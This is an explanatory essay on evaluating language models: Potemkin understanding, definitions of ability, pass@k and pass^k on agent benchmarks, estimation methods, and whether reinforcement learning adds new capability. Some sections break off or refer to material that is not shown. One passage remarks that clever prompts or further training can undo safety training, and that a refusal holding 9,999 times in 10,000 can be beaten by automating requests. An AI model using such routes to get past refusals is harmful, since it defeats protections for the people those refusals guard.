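A correct answer that is neither copied nor lucky can still mislead if the test was designed for people. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that exams work on people because people misunderstand ideas in a few regular ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will both define it and write it wrongly, so a correct definition is good evidence that a person understands.

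"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines an interpretation of a concept as a way of labeling every relevant piece of text as valid or invalid. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions such that any human interpretation that agrees with the correct one on those questions agrees with it everywhere. Because a model may have interpretations that no person has, it could answer every keystone question correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

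In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme. It then filled a gap in a poem with "soft", which had to rhyme with "out". When the researchers asked whether the two words rhymed, it correctly answered that they did not.

The team tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed to produce an example or edit one correctly 40% of the time on both tasks. They also misjudged whether a given example was valid about 27.5% of the time, which the paper reports as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate so that 1 means no better than guessing.

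*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the doubling makes the results look worse. However, the post halves all three figures, although the paper doubled only the one for judging examples. Its more serious complaint is that the researchers didn't give people the same tasks. Students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition may not be a keystone even for people. The post's author still doubts that people would fail as often as the models did.

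Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They gave examples of failures that, in their judgement, a person who understood the concept would not make, but these examples are no substitute for measuring people's error rate. They also tried stricter keystones. When the keystone was only a correct definition, models went on to answer ten further questions correctly, the criterion for understanding, in 19% of cases. When it also required four correct judgements of examples, the figure rose to 40%. An error rate of 27.5% spread evenly over all questions would produce ten correct answers in a row only about 4% of the time. The errors therefore probably cluster, with models handling some concepts well and others badly.

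Some of the failures may also reflect the demands of the test. Models process text as tokens and have no direct access to sound, so rhymes and syllables are hard for them. In another example, GPT-4o correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third, then gave an impossible length for the third side of a triangle whose other sides were 7 and 2. The prompt had told it to reply with a single number, so it couldn't work out the answer in writing.

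Prompting partly closed a similar gap in another field. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models can apply what they recognise about story characters' mental states. On one benchmark, a Llama model recognised those states 99.4% of the time but answered only 27.5% of questions correctly when it had to predict or judge behaviour. On the multi-step questions of a second benchmark, where the gaps were smaller, adding examples to the prompt raised the same model's accuracy from 40.9% to 61.5%. A model's failure to apply a concept can therefore depend partly on background conditions, such as whether the prompt includes examples.

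Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether models were consistent. They asked each model for an example or a counterexample of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether the text was an example. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is chance, scores ranged from 0.02 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o. In a broader version, models wrote and answered new questions related to ones they had already got right, then graded their own answers. The grades conflicted with the expected ones about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call the resulting rate a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model may also approve its own mistakes. This assumes that every conflict comes from a misunderstanding, but some could be chance slips.

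Newer models still contradict themselves. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) ran a larger set of such checks on ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the models averaged 0.89 when checking their own examples and 0.67 when checking their own counterexamples. Together, these scores are about as good as the average in the earlier study, though the two studies tested different concepts.

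Consistency does not guarantee correctness either. The more consistent models in that study were more likely to repeat medical mistakes that doctors had identified. The comparison covers only ten models, and within a single model, consistency on a topic did not predict mistakes on that topic. Even so, the result gives evaluators a reason not to treat a model's consistency as proof that it understands.

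Despite the potemkin results, the correct definitions are still evidence that the models can define the concepts. The results undermine the inference that the models can also use them, which rests on an assumption about people. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) adds some reason to doubt that this assumption applies to models. The 21 models in the study described abstract concepts differently from people, mentioning inner states less often, and larger models were no more similar to people. However, a different description is not necessarily a mistake, and the models showed a reasonable grasp of the same concepts when they rated them.

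### Objections to defining ability through trying

Harding and Sharadin's definition derives from a simpler one, that a person can do something if they would do it if they tried. Philosophers have criticized that idea for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a good golfer who tries an easy putt and misses, though she presumably had the ability to make it. Harding and Sharadin avoid this objection by requiring reliable success, but their definition then needs a threshold for reliability.

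Another objection concerns the conditions in which the person tries. In *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, Kittle (2023) imagines Mary, who can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while listening to heavy metal, and Marty, who can do it only while listening to classical music. No single set of normal conditions suits both, which is a problem for theories that define ability by what happens in normal conditions. Harding and Sharadin avoid this problem because they require only that some suitable conditions exist. They likewise recommend comparing models with each in the conditions that suit it best, as long as it is trying in those conditions.

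The hardest case for Harding and Sharadin comes from the philosopher Keith Lehrer. A man is so horrified by red sweets that he can't bring himself to reach for one. He would succeed if he tried to take one, so the simple definition implies that he can, yet he is plainly unable to. Harding and Sharadin see the same difficulty in a hypothetical model whose safety training worked so well that no prompt could get it to try to produce hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but it seems more natural to say that training had removed the ability. But clever prompts or a little further training can undo current safety training, so Harding and Sharadin conclude that it mostly leaves the ability in place and makes the model try less often.

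Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan offer a repair for the extreme case. They require that some action be "practically available" to the person that would lead to success if the person tried it. Kittle replies that a man might not know he has a phobia that prevents him from trying to take a red sweet. He could sensibly decide to take one, which would make the action available in their sense, and still be unable to try. Kittle's deeper objection is that such theories are circular, because they explain what people can do by what they can try to do, and trying is itself a way of acting.

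The charge has less force against Harding and Sharadin, because an evaluator can check how a model's output responds to changes without first deciding what the model is able to do. They also define "practically available" for language models as how likely the model is to produce text that counts as the action. This avoids the circularity but brings back the threshold problem. If a model refuses a harmful request 9,999 times in 10,000, the action is hardly available to someone who asks once but is available to someone who can automate the requests.

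## Twenty attempts per task: pass@k and pass^k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at the same task succeeds, and pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, measured both on Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 business tasks. They gave 18 models 20 attempts at every task, or 10,140 attempts per model. The tasks involve five invented companies: an online shop, a hotel chain, a car insurer, a bank and a consulting firm. An agent might have to refund part of an order or enrol a new employee in training courses. Another language model plays the customer or employee and reveals some facts only when the agent asks. The agent has software tools for reading and changing the company's records.

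When the conversation ends, the benchmark compares the company's database with the one correct result. The attempt fails if any change is missing or if the agent made an extra one. In one failed attempt, a newly promoted employee with read-only access to an internal program asked for permission to edit. The agent looked up the policy and confirmed his role. Its command to grant the permission then returned an error because he already had some access, and the agent never recovered.

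### From finding a solution to repeating it

Pass@k comes from tests of programming. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) took the score from a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues and gave it the formula that benchmarks still use. It tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, on 164 short programming problems. With one attempt per problem, Codex solved 28.8% of the problems. With 100 attempts per problem, at least one program passed the automatic checks for 70.2% of the problems. Codex's success probability was 90% on one example problem in the paper and 0.5% on another. At 0.5%, a hundred attempts have a 39% chance of producing at least one correct program.

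A high pass@k is useful in practice only if someone can pick out the correct answer. A version of Codex with extra training wrote at least one correct program in 100 attempts for 77.5% of the problems. When the researchers instead chose the program to which the model assigned the highest average probability, without running the checks, it was correct for only 44.5%. Some researchers also use pass@k to judge what further training could achieve, but others dispute this use.

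The best sampling temperature also depends on k. For one of the smaller Codex models, 0.2 worked best for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, which helps when only one has to be right. An evaluator who tunes the temperature for a high pass@100 may therefore make individual attempts worse.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where an agent has to handle each customer's request correctly the first time. Repeated success is only part of reliability, since it leaves out how much harm the failures do. The benchmark, a forerunner of Thinkingbox, has agents handle requests from simulated shoppers and airline passengers. OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best model at the time, succeeded on 61% of attempts at the shopping tasks, but its pass^8 was just under 25%. The agent ran at temperature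 zero and the simulated customer at temperature one, so much of the variation probably came from how the customer worded the same request.

### Estimating both scores by counting

The invented model that succeeded in three of ten attempts illustrates the estimates for k = 2. Of the 45 possible pairs of attempts, 3 contain two successes, 21 contain one, and 21 contain none. The estimate of pass@2 is the share of pairs with at least one success, 24/45 or about 53%. The estimate of pass^2 is the share with two successes, 3/45 or about 7%.

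Larger groups work the same way. Let n be the number of attempts, c the number of successes, and C(n, k) the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The estimates for one task are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k).

C(n − c, k) counts the groups that contain only failures, and C(c, k) counts those that contain only successes. Each is zero if there are too few attempts of that kind to fill a group. The evaluator then averages the estimates over all tasks. Chen and colleagues ran 200 attempts per problem for values of k up to 100, because running only k attempts and checking whether any succeeded gives a much noisier score.

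Both estimates are unbiased, meaning that over many repeats of the whole test, each would average out to the true value. If p is the model's success probability on the task, any two attempts chosen in advance both succeed with probability p². The share of successful pairs is an average over 45 pairs, each with this probability, so its expected value is also p². Because some pairs share attempts, the estimate is noisier than one from 45 separate pairs, but its expected value is the same.

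On average, plugging the observed success rate into the formula for independent attempts underestimates pass@k, as Chen and colleagues showed, and overestimates pass^k. With a rate of 0.3, this method gives 1 − 0.7² = 51% for pass@2 and 0.3² = 9% for pass^2. It is equivalent to drawing attempts with replacement, so the same attempt can appear twice in a pair. An attempt paired with itself counts as two successes or two failures, which raises the estimate of pass^2 and lowers that of pass@2.

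### Models with the same average

Suppose a model solves each of ten tasks half the time. Its pass@8 is 1 − 0.5⁸, or 99.6%, and its pass^8 is 0.5⁸, or 0.4%. A second model always solves five of the tasks and never solves the other five, so its pass@8 and pass^8 are both 50%. The two models have the same average success rate, but only the first solves more tasks when it can retry.

For the same reason, an evaluator can't calculate either score from an average. In the example from Milletarì and Kundu with an average of 35%, the agent's success rate was 20% on three quarters of its work and 80% on the rest. The correct method works out each task separately and then averages:

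pass@2 = 0.75 × (1 − 0.8²) + 0.25 × (1 − 0.2²) = 0.27 + 0.24 = 0.51

pass^2 = 0.75 × 0.2² + 0.25 × 0.8² = 0.03 + 0.16 = 0.19.

Using the average success probability of 0.35 gives 1 − 0.65² = 0.5775 for pass@2 and 0.35² = 0.1225 for pass^2. This overestimates pass@2 and underestimates pass^2, both by 0.0675, which is the variance of the success probabilities across the agent's tasks. The errors always equal the variance for k = 2, because the average of the squares exceeds the square of the average by that amount. For larger k, the errors go in the same direction but are no longer simply equal to the variance.

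Real benchmarks show the same pattern. If GPT-4o had succeeded 61% of the time on every shopping task, its pass^8 would have been 2%. On *E-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-step tool use, the open-weight model Kimi-K3 averaged 73.8% over three attempts. That rate on every task would give a pass@3 of 98% and a pass^3 of 40%, but the actual figures were 87.6% and 58.8%. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on answering questions about existing software, writing tests and reorganising code. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 43.5% of attempts. That rate on every task would give a pass^3 of 8%, but the model solved 29.2% of the tasks on all three attempts. In each case, the model was much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

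### Four models on Thinkingbox

Two of the models on Thinkingbox, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3, come close to the invented pair with equal averages.

| Model | Average success (pass@1) | pass@20 | Published pass^20 | Tasks never solved | Tasks solved 20 times out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 106 | 241 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 46.9% | 147 | 231 |
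| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% | 31 | 68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 84.8% | 11.8% | 77 | 44 |

The average success rates of Astra and Kimi-K3 differ by less than one percentage point, well within the margin of error. But Astra gave the same result in all 20 attempts on 378 of the 507 tasks. Kimi-K3 did so on only 99, and solved the other 408 on some attempts but not others.

The ranking therefore depends on which score is used. Of the 18 models, Astra comes fifth on average success, second on pass^20 and eleventh on pass@20. Kimi-K3 comes first on pass@20 and sixth on the other two. GPT-5.2 has the lowest average of the four, yet it solved more tasks at least once than Astra or Claude Opus 5 did. Claude's narrow lead over Astra on pass^20 is uncertain because their 95% confidence intervals almost coincide.

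Kimi-K3's results are strong evidence that it can do 476 of the tasks under some conditions. Luck is an unlikely explanation for most of these successes, since a typical task takes several correct actions and allows no wrong ones. Astra's failures are weaker evidence that it lacks the capability, because twenty failures in a row are still compatible with a success probability of up to about 14%. Faulty tasks can't explain most of the 147 tasks that Astra never solved, since Kimi-K3 solved at least 116 of them.

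A company would find it hard to benefit from Kimi-K3's high pass@20. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models. In 67% of them, the agent tried to change the records, ended the conversation normally and received no explicit error from its last command. Nobody could tell these failures from successes without checking the database. The benchmark also restores the original records before each attempt, but at a real hotel the first failure might already have cancelled the wrong booking.

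Pass^20 has a different weakness, because a single error outside the model is enough to fail a task. Thinkingbox counts server and software errors as failures. In one sample of 9,157 conversations, 63 ended in technical errors. If such errors occurred at that rate on every task, even a perfect agent would pass all 20 attempts only 87% of the time.

The simulated customer or employee can also make mistakes. Li and colleagues had two language models check its messages for consequential fabrications and contradictions. These checkers flagged 24% of its messages in conversations with GPT-5.2 and under 2% in conversations with Claude Opus 5. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of flags drawn from conversations with all the models. Even so, the simulated person may have caused some of GPT-5.2's inconsistency.

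### Nineteen successes out of twenty

With 20 attempts per task, there is only one possible group of 20, so the unbiased estimate of pass^20 for a task is 1 if every attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. A model's overall score is the share of tasks it solved on all 20 attempts. For Kimi-K3, that is 68 of 507, or 13.4%. Li and colleagues instead report 17.6%, because they used the shortcut of raising each task's observed success rate to the 20th power. With this shortcut, a task that Kimi-K3 solved 19 times adds 0.95²⁰, or 0.36 of a task, to its score, and one that it solved 18 times adds 0.12. Tasks that it solved on some but not all attempts add the equivalent of about 21 tasks in total.

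Li and colleagues chose the shortcut because the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with fewer than k successes, so it barely distinguishes weak models from one another. Grok-4.3, for example, did not succeed on all 20 attempts at any task, but still scored 0.7% with the shortcut. However, the shortcut's scores are too high. If a model's true success probability on a task is 90%, its chance of 20 successes in a row is 12%, but the shortcut gives an average estimate of about 26%. Milletarì and Kundu explain that raising a rate to a high power magnifies overestimates more than it shrinks underestimates.

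The published figure for Claude Opus 5 doesn't seem to have been calculated the same way, because it equals the plain count, 241 of 507. The shortcut could produce that number only if Claude had solved none of its partly solved tasks more than 14 times, which is unlikely given that it succeeded on about 60% of its attempts at them. The four models rank in the same order under either method.

Choosing a k well below the number of attempts reduces the problem. For a task with 18 successes in 20 attempts, the unbiased estimate of pass^8 is 35% and the shortcut gives 43%. At such a k, the unbiased estimate also gives partial credit for tasks the model fails only a few times.

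### More attempts or more tasks

Any benchmark average has two sources of uncertainty. One is the noise between attempts at the same task, and the other is that a different selection of tasks would have given a different average. Milletarì and Kundu separate them with a standard result from statistics. If an evaluator draws M tasks at random from a larger population and makes N attempts at each, the variance of the average success rate is

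(B + W/N) / M.

B is the variance of the true success probability across tasks, and W is the variance of a single attempt, p(1 − p), averaged over tasks. More attempts per task reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both.

Suppose an evaluator tests 20 tasks whose success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. With one attempt per task, the standard error of the average is 11.2 percentage points. Twenty attempts per task reduce it to 6.8 points, but further attempts cannot bring it below 6.5 points.

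Evaluators sometimes miss this limit by treating every attempt as a new task. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, Milletarì and Kundu found that this mistake gave a standard error of 2.5 points instead of the correct 7.3. Raghavendra and colleagues calculated their margins of error from individual attempts, which gives ±3.3 points for GPT-5.4. That is too narrow for a claim about such software tasks in general. The correct margin lies between that figure and about ±5.8 points, which would apply if the three attempts at a task always had the same outcome.

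The same formula gives a rough measure of how Astra and Kimi-K3 differ. The total variance of a single attempt at a random task is B + W. The standard errors that Li and colleagues published imply that differences between tasks account for about 85% of this variance for Astra and a little under half for Kimi-K3. After 20 attempts per task, noise between attempts contributes only about 5% of the variance in Kimi-K3's average, and even less in Astra's. More attempts per task would hardly make either average more precise as an estimate for business tasks in general, though they would help show which individual tasks a model can be trusted with.

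If an evaluator only wants to know how well a model does on these 507 tasks, B no longer matters, and more attempts can make the estimate as precise as the evaluator likes. For claims about business work in general, the tasks also have to be representative. Li and colleagues don't claim that theirs are, and they left out tasks with more than one defensible outcome.

### When attempts are not independent

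All of these formulas assume that attempts at the same task are independent. To keep them independent, Li and colleagues give each attempt a fresh copy of the database and its own connection to the tools. Otherwise, an agent might find that an earlier attempt had already issued the refund.

Attempts can also succeed or fail together because they share a cause. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time when its servers are quiet and 10% when they are busy, and they are busy half the time. If someone makes eight attempts in one session, there is about a 22% chance that all eight succeed and the same chance that all eight fail. Treating the attempts as independent, with a success rate of 50%, would put both chances at 0.4%. Spreading the attempts over several days lets the evaluator see both conditions, but it doesn't help a customer who makes every retry in the same busy hour.

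In real use, people often change the prompt after a failure, and an agent that sees an error message may try another approach. Later attempts can then be better than the first, in which case pass@k underestimates the value of retrying. An agent can also repeat its first mistake if it continues from its earlier work. Milletarì and Kundu leave dependent attempts to future research.

A more basic error is to count things that aren't attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes software that treats the automatic checks on a single program as separate attempts. If the program passes four checks out of ten, the formula gives a pass@5 of 98%, although the model made one attempt and it failed. In the paper's simulated benchmark, this mistake raised scores from 0–12% to 96–98%. The paper says that current benchmarks make the same mistake, but its figures come from its own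 software and simulated agents, so it is unclear how common the mistake is.

### Estimating the success probability directly

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing pass@k with a Bayesian estimate of the success probability. The basic version starts with a uniform prior, which treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After c successes in n attempts, the estimate for a task is (c + 1)/(n + 2). Three successes in ten attempts give an estimate of 33%, with a 95% chance that the true value lies between 11% and 61%. Ten failures in ten attempts give an estimate of 8% rather than zero.

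With a uniform prior, this method ranks models in the same order as their average success rates. Hariri and colleagues tested it with 80 attempts per question on four sets of competition mathematics problems. On one set, the ranking of 11 models settled into its final order after an average of 44 attempts, compared with about 70 for the best version of pass@k. On another, neither method's ranking reliably settled within 80 attempts. Small differences take many attempts to confirm. In a simulation with 30 questions, an evaluator needed 199 attempts per question to be 95% confident of the order of two models with average success rates of 60.8% and 62.1%.

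The comparison favours the Bayesian method, however, because the "final order" is the order of average success over all 80 attempts. Pass@k measures something else, and it ranks the models differently on Thinkingbox for a good reason. The proposal makes sense for an evaluator who wants the average, but it doesn't replace pass@k for one who wants to know whether retries will help. The margins of error also cover only the noise between attempts at a fixed set of questions.

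Hariri and colleagues also allow other priors, such as one based on results from an older version of the same model. In their simulations, such a prior improved rankings when there were few new attempts, but giving the old results too much weight made rankings worse once there were more.

Claims of reliability depend heavily on the choice of prior. Suppose a model has solved a task in 20 out of 20 attempts. With a uniform prior, its estimated success probability is 21/22, or 95%, and its chance of solving the task in all of the next 20 attempts is 21/41, or 51%. That is probably too low for Claude Opus 5, which had perfect records on nearly half the tasks. A prior based on its results on the other tasks would give a higher figure.

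## Does reinforcement learning add ability or make it dependable?

A developer whose model solves a task only occasionally can train it further to try to make it succeed every time. For mathematics and programming, the usual method is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and a program marks each one right (1) or wrong (0). Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. A common version, GRPO, scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average mark from the attempt's mark and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are right, each right one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

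Reinforcement learning raises benchmark scores a great deal. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether it gives a model new abilities or only makes it better at using those of the base model (the model before this training). They concluded that it adds nothing fundamentally new. The paper won a runner-up award for best paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and started a dispute that continues.

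### Coverage grows with the number of attempts

The argument builds on *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which measured coverage, the share of problems a model solves in at least one of k attempts. Coverage is pass@k averaged over a benchmark. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from software projects, an open DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%.

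Coverage kept growing up to 10,000 attempts on several benchmarks. On MATH, a set of competition-style problems, a small Llama model's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. As with Codex, picking out the correct answers was harder. The best automatic method for choosing an answer improved only from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range.

Yue and colleagues used coverage for a different purpose: to find which problems a model could solve at all, whether or not anyone could identify the correct attempt. Brown and colleagues had already noted that, with unlimited attempts, any model that gives every possible text some probability will solve every problem. Yue and colleagues acknowledged this, but replied that base models produced correct answers within 128 to 1,024 attempts, which a laboratory can feasibly run.

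### Curves that cross

Yue and colleagues compared base and trained versions of Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. They used six mathematics benchmarks, from school word problems to AIME 2024, a hard American competition for school students. They also tested programming and problems with diagrams, but the starting models for those tests already had some training to follow instructions. They gave the base models no worked examples in the prompt, which made the comparison harder for the base models.

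At k = 1, the trained models led, in one comparison by nearly 30 percentage points. As k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128.

Longer training widened the difference. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 821 olympiad-style problems that were not in its training set.

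| GRPO training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues concluded that training makes a model more likely to choose good solutions it could already produce, but also makes it lose some others. Their lists of solved problems support this. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems and the trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a group of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved. By contrast, a distilled model, which had learned from the written solutions of a stronger model, beat its base model at every k.

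They also checked how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's solutions. For two AIME problems, they calculated the average probability that the base model gave to the tokens in the trained model's answers. The base model seemed likely to produce such answers. But two problems are a small sample, and an average over hundreds of tokens can hide a few unlikely ones on which the solution depends.

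The crossing is also less regular than the paper's summary suggests. Yue and colleagues tried five other training algorithms on the olympiad-style problems, and three of them matched or slightly beat the base model at k = 256. The largest lead was 0.6 points, or about five problems. On MATH500, an easier benchmark, all six algorithms slightly beat the base model. The evidence that training adds little new coverage is therefore stronger than the evidence that it always removes some.

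A trained model may still be able to solve a problem that has disappeared from its solved list. If training lowers the success probability on a problem from 1% to 0.1%, its pass@128 falls from 72% to 12%. The trained model would probably fail all 128 attempts, but it could still produce the solution. For both the base and trained models, "solvable" means only that the success probability is high enough for a solution to show up in a given number of attempts.

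### How far guessing can go

Rare successes are poor evidence of mathematical ability if a model can reach them by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that picked one at random would be right once in a thousand attempts, so its pass@1024 would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 64%.

With the largest number of attempts, random guessing among the thousand possible answers would solve about 19 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, as many as the trained 7-billion-parameter model and four fewer than the base model. A real model's answers aren't spread evenly over those thousand numbers, so it may guess correctly more or less often. But the count of solved problems can't by itself show that a model reasoned its way to the hardest ones. This objection matters most at the right-hand end of the curves, where models get the most attempts, because with 128 attempts the chance of guessing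 a problem's answer is only 12%.

Brown and colleagues report a suspicious result for Pythia-160M, a model that was tiny even for its time. It solved 0.27% of MATH problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. On programming contest problems, where a program must pass a set of tests, it solved none in 10,000 attempts. They suggest that Pythia had seen too little code in training. Another likely reason is that a short number is much easier to produce by chance than a working program.

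Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by manually reading solutions to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model solved 25 such school word problems, and 24 had at least one correct chain of reasoning. For AIME, they first removed problems that the model could occasionally answer without showing any work. Of the hardest remaining problems that the base model solved, five out of six had at least one valid solution, leaving aside one unclear case. For the trained model, four out of six did. The programming results, which guessing can hardly explain, followed the same pattern as the mathematics. So luck inflates the base models' coverage but doesn't account for all of it.

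### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, made the check systematic. Their score, CoT-Pass@K, uses the usual pass@k formula but counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the model's written reasoning, are correct. They compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a trained version of it. Judged on answers alone, the base model caught up, as before. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended.

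Another language model, with 8 billion parameters, judged the reasoning. Wen and colleagues ran it several times on each solution and checked some of the hardest cases themselves. Even a fallible judge removes most lucky answers. If it wrongly approved one in ten of the random guesser's correct answers, the guesser's score at 1,024 attempts would fall from 64% to about 10%. Bias against the base model is harder to rule out. The judge had to find the reasoning complete as well as accurate, so it might reject a base model's solution for skipping steps even if the reasoning was sound.

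The advantage also didn't appear on every benchmark. On two easier ones, the base model solved most problems properly within a few attempts, and on Minerva the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues attribute the Minerva result to that benchmark's physics questions and free-form answers, which were unlike the training problems.

They also explain how marking only the answers can improve the reasoning. Suppose valid reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time, flawed reasoning does so 10% of the time, and a fifth of the attempts are valid. The average mark is then 0.26 out of 1. Because valid attempts average 0.9 and flawed ones 0.1, GRPO makes valid reasoning more likely and flawed reasoning less likely without examining the reasoning itself. This depends on flawed reasoning leading to wrong answers more often than valid reasoning does. In their training run, many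 correct answers to easy questions still rested on flawed reasoning after 180 steps.

These results weaken the claim that the base model could already do everything the trained one can. They don't show that the base model couldn't produce the valid solutions, since a solution that appears once in 5,000 attempts will usually be missing from a sample of 1,024.

### Longer training and larger models

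Another reply is that Yue and colleagues' models had not trained for long enough. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that longer training in its earlier ProRL project widened the range of problems a model could solve, but that after thousands of steps the gains shrank and performance sometimes got worse. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL team saw new patterns of reasoning but acknowledged some loss of coverage. The team suspected that earlier experiments had covered only one subject, such as mathematics, and stopped before the model had begun to explore. This conjecture might explain why more training reduced coverage in Yue and colleagues' experiment.

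Wen and colleagues also cite the AceReason-Nemotron paper, which reports that training improved coverage at up to 1,024 attempts. The trained model kept its lead over the base model on a recent programming benchmark. This is better evidence than a lead on AIME because the base model can't pass the programming tests by guessing.

The largest experiment so far, *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), found both effects in turn. During training of a base model with a trillion parameters, pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. Tang and colleagues call these phases "discovery" and "sharpening". The early rise in pass@1024 contradicts the view that reinforcement learning can never extend coverage. But the base model rarely worked through problems step by step, so it may have gained much of the early coverage simply by starting to do so. Tang and colleagues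 describe the newly found patterns as dormant and call the model's original training a rigid upper bound. The plateau doesn't establish such a bound, because it might have moved with a different selection of problems or a longer response limit, which they expect to help.

One would expect a plateau if the remaining problems gave the model nothing to learn from. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that when every attempt at a problem fails, there is no successful reasoning to reinforce, even though these are the problems on which the model most needs help. Tang and colleagues' software made 16 attempts per problem, so a problem with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt would yield a correct answer in less than 2% of groups. The paper proposes a curriculum that helps the model through the choice and order of problems. If that works,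 the limit comes partly from how developers run the training.

### What changes inside an answer

Other experiments support Yue and colleagues' main observation. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school word problems that a small Qwen model got wrong at temperature zero before training and right afterwards. In 64 sampled attempts per problem, the base model solved all 29 at least once, with an average success rate of 23.5% per attempt. Training made these solutions dependable, but most had not been rare beforehand. The paper also found that short training mainly improved the format of answers, while sustained training added a modest gain in reasoning.

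Milletarì and Kundu found a similar pattern on Thinkingbox, the benchmark of business tasks, where a model is very unlikely to succeed by guessing. Further training raised the average success rate of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model from about 52% to 61%. At k = 5, the difference in coverage was no longer statistically significant, and at k = 20 it had almost vanished. The trained model's pass^k was higher, though, so a company would notice the improvement even if the model could do few new tasks. At the invented bank, the success rate rose on 69 tasks but fell on 28.

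Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked at where in an answer the improvement comes from. They tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model on 120 AIME problems before and after training. Training raised the success rate from 10.0% to 19.3%. In a separate run with 512 attempts per problem, the trained model led by 8 to 10 points in pass@k up to k = 64, but both models scored about 61% at k = 256.

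The two models then wrote answers together. At each token, software compared the models' first choices. If these differed, it used the trained model's choice, and otherwise it let the base model write. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, yet the success rate rose to 18.4%, an increase equal to 90% of the gain from training. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, raised its success rate to 13.2%.

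The base model could evidently write most of a good solution but often made a wrong choice along the way. These errors weren't simple to correct. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed points cut its success rate to 4.5%. Zhang and colleagues also tried a sampling method that makes the base model's likely answers even more likely, but it brought no consistent gain on AIME. Exaggerating the base model's existing preferences therefore doesn't have the same effect as training, in which the model has to learn which of its possible choices are good. This makes "sharpening" a slightly misleading name for what training does.

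The combined system also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, significantly more than the trained model alone. Its lead over the base model was about as large but statistically uncertain. The trained model had learned useful choices that didn't show up in its own coverage, perhaps because its outputs had also become less varied. Zhang and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove training created solutions the base model could never have reached.

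### What one success in a thousand is worth

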